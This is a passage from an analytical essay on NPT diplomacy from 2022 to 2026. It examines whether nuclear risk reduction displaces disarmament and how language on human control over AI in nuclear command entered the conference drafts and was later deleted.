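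States also disagree about which risks to reduce. In January 2022 the European Leadership Network and a French research foundation described NPT parties as divided between "nuclear" and "strategic" risks. Strategic risk reduction deals with any conflict between nuclear powers that might escalate, so a government can pursue it while leaving deterrence intact. Nuclear risk reduction focuses more on the weapons and the doctrines for their use. The Western powers' paper uses "strategic", and the Stockholm Initiative used both words for its standing item, presumably to keep everyone's support. Sethi and Samudra report that when the final 2026 draft adopted "strategic risk reduction", the New Agenda Coalition objected that it "opened the door for more conditionalities".

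American allies and TPNW parties can therefore agree to the same wording while disagreeing about whether nuclear deterrence is acceptable until disarmament is achieved. They also differ on who must act. The 2026 proposal addresses its main Article VI demands to the nuclear-weapon States, whereas the New Agenda Coalition also wants immediate action from allies that rely on those states' weapons. A Japanese or German diplomat can support nearly every measure on the list and still want American protection to continue.

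### Has risk reduction crowded out disarmament?

BASIC's *Advancing Strategic Risk Reduction in Europe* reports that some non-nuclear-weapon States worry that the nuclear-weapon States use the language of risk reduction to distract from disarmament. The paper traces this worry, which predates the AI proposals, to slow progress in the years before the 2015 conference. That history explains why governments are suspicious, but it does not show that they are right.

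Whether risk reduction competes with disarmament depends partly on what counts as risk reduction. The catalogue of measures in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, opens with a chapter on arms control and disarmament that includes stockpile reductions. Under a definition that broad, a treaty cutting arsenals is itself risk reduction, so the two cannot compete. The claim that they do makes sense only for narrower measures, such as hotlines, notifications and AI pledges.

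The standing item that the Stockholm Initiative proposed would have used some of the conference's limited sessions on disarmament. But the 2022 conference did not create the item, so the proposal took no time from other disarmament discussions.

Bargaining over drafts in 2026 offers better evidence. The five nuclear-weapon States did not accept firmer commitments on risk in return for weaker ones on disarmament, as they would have if governments were trading one subject for the other. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball 2026) reports that the five "methodically forced the removal" of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The paragraph on human control disappeared as well. A general reference to strategic risk reduction survived, probably because it required little of anyone. The five seem to have resisted firm commitments of both kinds, and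 there is no sign that they would have accepted negotiations if the other states had dropped risk reduction.

There is stronger evidence that risk reduction earns governments credit. BASIC (2025) found that NPT parties frequently claim responsibility to justify their own practices while criticising those of others. The Western powers' paper calls their practices "consistent with" Article VI but does not say that they fulfil it. Non-nuclear states have themselves made credit easier to claim, because both the Stockholm Initiative and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative ask nuclear-weapon States to include risk-reduction measures in their national reports on the treaty. A government with a growing arsenal could claim credit by listing many such measures. The 2026 proposal limits this danger by asking for the numbers of warheads, delivery vehicles and dismantled systems in the same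 reports.

Advocates sometimes go further than governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) describes risk reduction as gaining ground "as a viable alternative" now that the grand bargain has stalled. The institute, which promotes its own crisis-communication system, adds that risk reduction is not a substitute for disarmament, but the objecting states fear that it will be treated as an alternative. The institute also reports that 50 countries supported a Swiss-led statement on risk reduction, and that Brazil, a New Agenda Coalition member, joined the United States and the United Kingdom in asking for such measures to be given priority. This support shows that risk reduction is popular, but it doesn't show that disarmament suffered as a result.

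Governments turned to risk reduction when arms control was already failing, which suggests that risk reduction did not cause the original stall in disarmament. The United States and Russia signed New START, their last treaty limiting strategic arsenals, in 2010. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, the year the Stockholm Initiative began.

The lack of progress on disarmament has more direct causes. New START expired in February 2026, and Kimball notes that no nuclear-armed states are now negotiating limits or reductions. At the Review Conference, the United States pointed to China's build-up and proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and testing. China and Russia replied that Washington had missed chances to negotiate a successor to New START, and urged it to consider Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year. BASIC observes that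 modernisation has replaced reduction as the normal policy of nuclear-armed states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the conference's lack of progress to the Iran war and to the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

None of these explanations depends on risk reduction having diverted anyone from disarmament. Risk reduction may still do some harm by giving a government that has already decided against cuts something else to show its critics, which makes it easier to refuse.

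Cold War history also offers little evidence that risk reduction competes with disarmament. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up risk-reduction centres, and three months later they signed the INF Treaty. The centres then carried the notifications the treaty required. Brustlein, in *Strategic Risk Reduction between Nuclear-Weapons Possessors*, argues that such measures have brought "concrete security benefits" and can lay the foundations for wider restraint. They do not reliably lead to cuts, though. The Soviet arsenal grew for more than twenty years after the two governments set up their hotline in 1963.

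### Pelopidas and Egeland's objection

*The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (Pelopidas and Egeland, 2024), published in *International Affairs*, is the main scholarly attack on risk reduction. It draws on historical research, archives and theories of why complex systems fail. It also examines the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a nuclear threat can work by leaving "something to chance". In his account, a state raises a danger that neither side fully controls and hopes that the other gives way. This supports the New Agenda Coalition's point that deterrence depends on risk.

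Pelopidas and Egeland argue that risk analysis requires knowledge that nobody has, makes officials overconfident, and gives diplomats too little guidance. On the last point, in *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, an OUPblog summary of their article, they observe that people have invoked risk reduction to justify deep cuts, new weapons and renewed nuclear testing. Without a way to measure the risk, nobody can settle which of these policies lowers it.

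Evidence from archives and accident theory can show that experts have been too confident and that the language of risk is open to abuse. But it does not measure what a conference gave up, so it cannot show that risk reduction has displaced disarmament.

The two scholars accept that electronic locks on warheads, crisis communications or changes in doctrine can be worthwhile, and they agree that restraint is better than nothing when larger changes are out of reach. They advise asking for de-alerting or no first use directly, on grounds of principle or restraint, and dropping risk reduction as the overall frame.

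A demand for human control fits that advice well. A government doesn't need to estimate how much AI raises the yearly chance of nuclear war to hold that no machine should decide to kill millions of people. Put that way, the demand does not depend on anyone's claim to be able to manage nuclear weapons safely, and a state that rejects deterrence altogether can make it too.

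## How the objection affected AI and emerging-technology proposals, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 to 2026, the objection that risk reduction might take the place of disarmament affected the drafts, but in the public record no state blocked an AI proposal on that ground. Conference presidents added sentences to the risk-reduction paragraphs that addressed the objecting states' concern. Some of those states also wanted the text to include human control over nuclear weapons. That language was dropped in May 2026 after Russia objected that it was unnecessary, not that it might take the place of disarmament.

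### The 2022 drafts

On 16 August 2022, Main Committee I of the NPT Review Conference produced a draft report that gave the objecting states most of what they wanted on risk reduction. Paragraph 18 described risk reduction as "an interim measure pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Parties would also have agreed that it "does not legitimize the continued existence of nuclear weapons" and is no substitute for "tangible progress" on disarmament obligations. Paragraph 17 endorsed risk reduction, recognising the importance of measures against miscalculation, accident and misperception. The draft contained nothing on AI or other emerging technologies.

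The NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022) followed ten days later. Paragraph 187.36 would have had parties reaffirm that risk reduction is "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament", a formula that the co-chairs of the CEND group also used. The paragraph does not repeat the committee's point about legitimacy. That alone doesn't prove that anyone deleted the point, because the committee was reviewing the past, while paragraph 187 listed what parties would do next. The President also placed much of the committee's wording in a separate part of his paper.

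The words "nor a prerequisite" probably mattered more to the objecting states than the sentence on legitimacy, because they rule out delaying disarmament until risks are lower, while a statement about legitimacy does not require any government to act.

The President also tied risk reduction to disarmament in the commitments themselves. Under paragraph 187.37, the five nuclear-weapon States would have pursued risk-reduction measures "while taking forward the implementation of their nuclear disarmament commitments". They would have kept their weapons at "the lowest possible alert levels" and reported on their progress at later meetings.

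The paragraph offered much less on new technology. The five would have intensified their dialogue, with each other and with non-nuclear-weapon States, on subjects including "the potential implications of emerging technologies". The paragraph did not commit them to human control, although France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made that pledge just before the conference. The objection probably does not explain the omission, because the Stockholm Initiative had asked only for talks and research on AI, and the Western governments had made their pledge in a paper that condemned Russia.

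Paragraph 187.35 is more awkward for the objecting states. It called on parties to implement their disarmament-related commitments, "including those related to risk reduction", in a way that others could monitor. The five nuclear-weapon States would have reported twice in each review cycle, using a standard form that covered arsenals, doctrines and risk-reduction measures. Non-nuclear-weapon States would have gained a regular occasion to question them on these subjects. But a government could also have listed a hotline or an AI pledge as a disarmament-related commitment it had kept, even though the President's next paragraph rejected risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament.

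None of this wording took effect, including the modest line on emerging technologies, because the conference did not adopt the document. Flatoff and Kimball recount that Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The President's draft had stressed the "paramount importance" of control by Ukraine's authorities over nuclear sites in areas of armed conflict.

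### The Preparatory Committees

The closing meeting of the 2024 session in Geneva shows most clearly how the objecting states fought over a text. According to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024), the chair, Kazakhstan's Rakhmetullin, circulated a draft summary on the evening of 31 July. The building was closed the next day, so he consulted the regional groups separately and issued a revised version early on 2 August. Delegations discussed it that morning.

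Egypt's delegate, Hassan, described what he called a familiar pattern, in which a first draft reflects the majority's views, the nuclear-weapon States apply intense pressure, and the revised text then contains "massive rollbacks" of disarmament commitments. He objected that the chair had reattributed important statements to "some States parties" in the disarmament section but not in the non-proliferation section. Brazil similarly complained that new paragraphs reflected the position of a single state.

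The other speakers concentrated on disarmament, deterrence and the TPNW:

- Indonesia, for the non-aligned NPT parties, said disarmament must not depend on the geopolitical security environment.
- Ireland and New Zealand rejected new wording that they thought legitimised a "responsible versus irresponsible" distinction between nuclear threats.
- Mexico said that references to preconditions had weakened the disarmament paragraphs.
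- South Africa regretted language that sought to legitimise nuclear deterrence.
- Cuba and New Zealand objected to a passage doubting the value of the TPNW. Egypt noted that the 2023 draft summary had avoided such language.

No speaker raised AI. These states mostly pressed for more risk reduction. Indonesia asked for a strong call on all nuclear-weapon States to adopt no first use until the weapons are eliminated, and Egypt wanted firmer wording about the states that support such policies.

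Iran is a partial exception. Its delegate, Balouji, complained that the revised text included support for a treaty on mutual no first use, "contrary to what had previously been agreed", and said that arms control had no place in the context of the NPT. No other non-aligned state at the meeting came as close to resisting a risk-reduction proposal. But Iran's stated reason was the departure from agreed wording, and it did not claim that a no-first-use treaty would replace disarmament.

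By then, states were also raising other disputes under the label "risk reduction". China reminded the 2024 meeting that its 2023 working paper on nuclear risk reduction had urged one party to halt deployment of a global missile-defence system. A paragraph endorsing risk reduction in general would have left unclear whether it covered such a halt.

The 2025 session ended without recommendations for the Review Conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*. Delegates also did not adopt the chair's draft decision on strengthening the review process. The 2026 conference therefore began with no agreed recommendation on AI or any other substantive issue.

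### Military AI and the 2025 General Assembly resolution

In April 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement made four requests about military AI: an inclusive process within the United Nations, respect for international law, access to AI for peaceful purposes, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity.

The last two requests resemble the bargain over nuclear energy, in which developing states accept controls and expect access in return. Indonesia complained again in Geneva in 2024 about restrictions on exports of peaceful nuclear technology. These states may therefore have a second reason to be wary of some AI proposals, such as rules that a few supplier governments write among themselves. This concern hardly applies to a promise by nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of their weapons, because such a promise does not restrict other states' access to technology.

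Later that year Mexico submitted a draft resolution on the dangers of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to Sethi and Samudra, the resolution pressed the nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over those systems. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, which includes the "not a substitute" condition.

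Mexico belongs to the New Agenda Coalition and is a party to the TPNW, so it holds a strong form of the objection. But it promoted a measure on AI in nuclear command without waiting for progress on disarmament. In this case the objection qualified the proposal but did not prevent it.

### Human control in the 2026 drafts

At the 2026 Review Conference, the Non-Aligned Movement used one paragraph both to repeat that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament and to call for full and effective human control over nuclear weapons "pending their total elimination". The word "pending" makes human control an interim requirement, at least in principle, which makes it harder for a government to argue that the group has accepted well-supervised arsenals. According to Sethi and Samudra, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea also supported some version of the human-control language. Cambodia said that no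 state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

The President, Do Hung Viet, issued a "Draft Zero" on 6 May, midway through the second week. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that the 2022 conference did not have a comparable draft until its final week. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial comparison of Draft Zero with its first revision, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The comparison is unverified, but its quotations match the UN's published account where the two overlap.

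According to that comparison, paragraph 57 of the zero draft stated that risk-reduction measures "can not substitute" for efforts towards total elimination. Paragraph 61 called for human control over nuclear weapons "at all times", again pending elimination, as well as "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among all parties and agreed measures to limit the risks from emerging technologies. Both parts of the non-aligned position were in the text from the start. However, the sentence on substitution omitted the 2022 phrase "nor a prerequisite", so its wording was already somewhat weaker for the objecting states than in 2022 before negotiations on the draft began.

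Delegations at first tended to ask for more than the draft offered. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported the language on human control. Several said the draft did not deal adequately with AI in nuclear command, and several wanted it to explicitly require nuclear-weapon States to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

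The table shows the wording in all five drafts. Its sources are the unofficial comparison for the first two drafts, Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) for the second and third revisions, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) for the last draft.

| Draft | Date in May 2026 | Human control | AI and emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
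| Zero draft | 6 | Over nuclear weapons, at all times | Agree measures to limit risks |
| First revision | 13 | Over decisions to use the weapons, at all times | Agree measures to limit risks, naming AI |
| Second revision | 17 | "Full and effective", at all times | Limit risks, naming AI |
| Third revision | 21 | Removed | Discuss "risks and benefits" |
| Fourth revision | 22 | Absent | Discuss "risks and benefits" |

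The first revision strengthened the zero draft's paragraph by naming AI, but weakened it by replacing control over the weapons with "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". The phrase "human control and involvement" came from the three Western powers' 2022 pledge, but the revision left out the pledge's word "informing", which had extended it to warning and analysis. The revision was therefore narrower than what three of the five nuclear-weapon states had already promised.

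In this revision, Viet also welcomed the nuclear-weapon States' statements on human control, which gave them some credit for restraint. But he moved the sentence on substitution to the start of the paragraph listing risk-reduction measures, making it harder to quote the list without that condition.

The second revision changed the wording to call for "full and effective" human control, the Non-Aligned Movement's own phrase. The movement's influence is the most likely explanation for the change. If so, the movement, which insists that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament, strengthened the AI paragraph four days before that paragraph was removed.

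The third revision had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93, by Elbahtimy's count. It dropped all explicit language on human control and instead included discussion of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies in a list of risk-reduction topics. The second revision had also urged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including the lowest feasible alert levels and agreements to notify each other and exchange data. The third only called on them to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce strategic risks.

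Viet made some of these changes because he had to cut the document by half. Length does not explain why he changed a request to agree on measures into a request to explore them, or why he dropped the reference to human control, which he could have kept in a single line.

### Russia's objection

Sethi and Samudra report that the human-control text was deleted after Russia objected. InDepthNews (2026) states that Russia "alone" had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. The objection and the deletion are well supported, but the claim that no other state objected is harder to check.

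Viet opened the plenary negotiations on the second revision with the preamble, and the United Nations' machine-generated transcript (2026) records Russia's opening comments on the preamble's first paragraphs. The AI paragraph came much later in the document. Some states then asked to close the talks to observers, and the account in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) stops at paragraph 14. Other nuclear-weapon States could have opposed the human-control text in private, or declined to defend it.

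Sethi and Samudra attribute the refusal to the nuclear-armed states as a group, which they believe want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That is a guess about motives, and their account names only Russia as an objector. The United States told the closing session that it had been ready to join consensus on the fourth revision, which contained no human-control language, but this is not evidence that it asked for the omission.

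Russia's position is odd because it accepts the principle of human involvement. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* quotes a Russian paper affirming that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind. All five nuclear-weapon States have now endorsed human involvement in some form, the others through the Western pledge of 2022 and the Chinese-American statement of 2024.

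A government may still want to keep a principle it accepts out of an NPT document. It can interpret or revise a national statement as it likes, but 190 other parties can quote an agreed text as a standard. The paragraph also called for transparent discussions of how states maintain human control, which might have led to questions about secret command systems. Either concern could explain Russia's resistance, though Russia reportedly objected only that the reference was unnecessary.

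The "no substitute" condition does not appear to have played a part in this. It was a separate sentence, and Russia reportedly complained about human control. The New Agenda Coalition did oppose the final draft's turn to "strategic risk reduction", but its argument was against making disarmament conditional. It said that states could not wait for "a speculative state of so-called strategic stability" before they disarmed. The coalition had itself asked for human control over AI in command systems, so it lost a measure it wanted.

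### Iran and the end of the conference

The fourth revision appeared in the early hours of 22 May, the last day. It had more detail on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and other confidence-building measures. According to the United Nations, it weakened or dropped elements of the zero draft, including no first use, a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. The objecting states thus faced a text that kept more on risk reduction than on disarmament, although the specific commitment on AI had also been removed.

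That imbalance did not decide the outcome. Viet told reporters that there were difficulties with more than one section, but that the sentence saying Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" was a very important reason for the impasse. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of earlier language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

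Even with a compromise over Iran, the parties would have adopted a document without the human-control paragraph, which Viet had removed the day before. On emerging technologies, the document would have called only for discussions, roughly as the 2022 draft had.

They would probably also have gained a better way to question the nuclear-weapon States. The third revision provided for a session on each nuclear-weapon State's national report at Review Conferences, with the UN disarmament office collecting questions in advance. A non-nuclear-weapon State could have used such a session to ask where AI was already operating in a command system and who could overrule it. On the final day the United States, with Japan's support, proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Russia rejected the proposal and China objected to taking one part out of the package, so the conference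 did not adopt the section.
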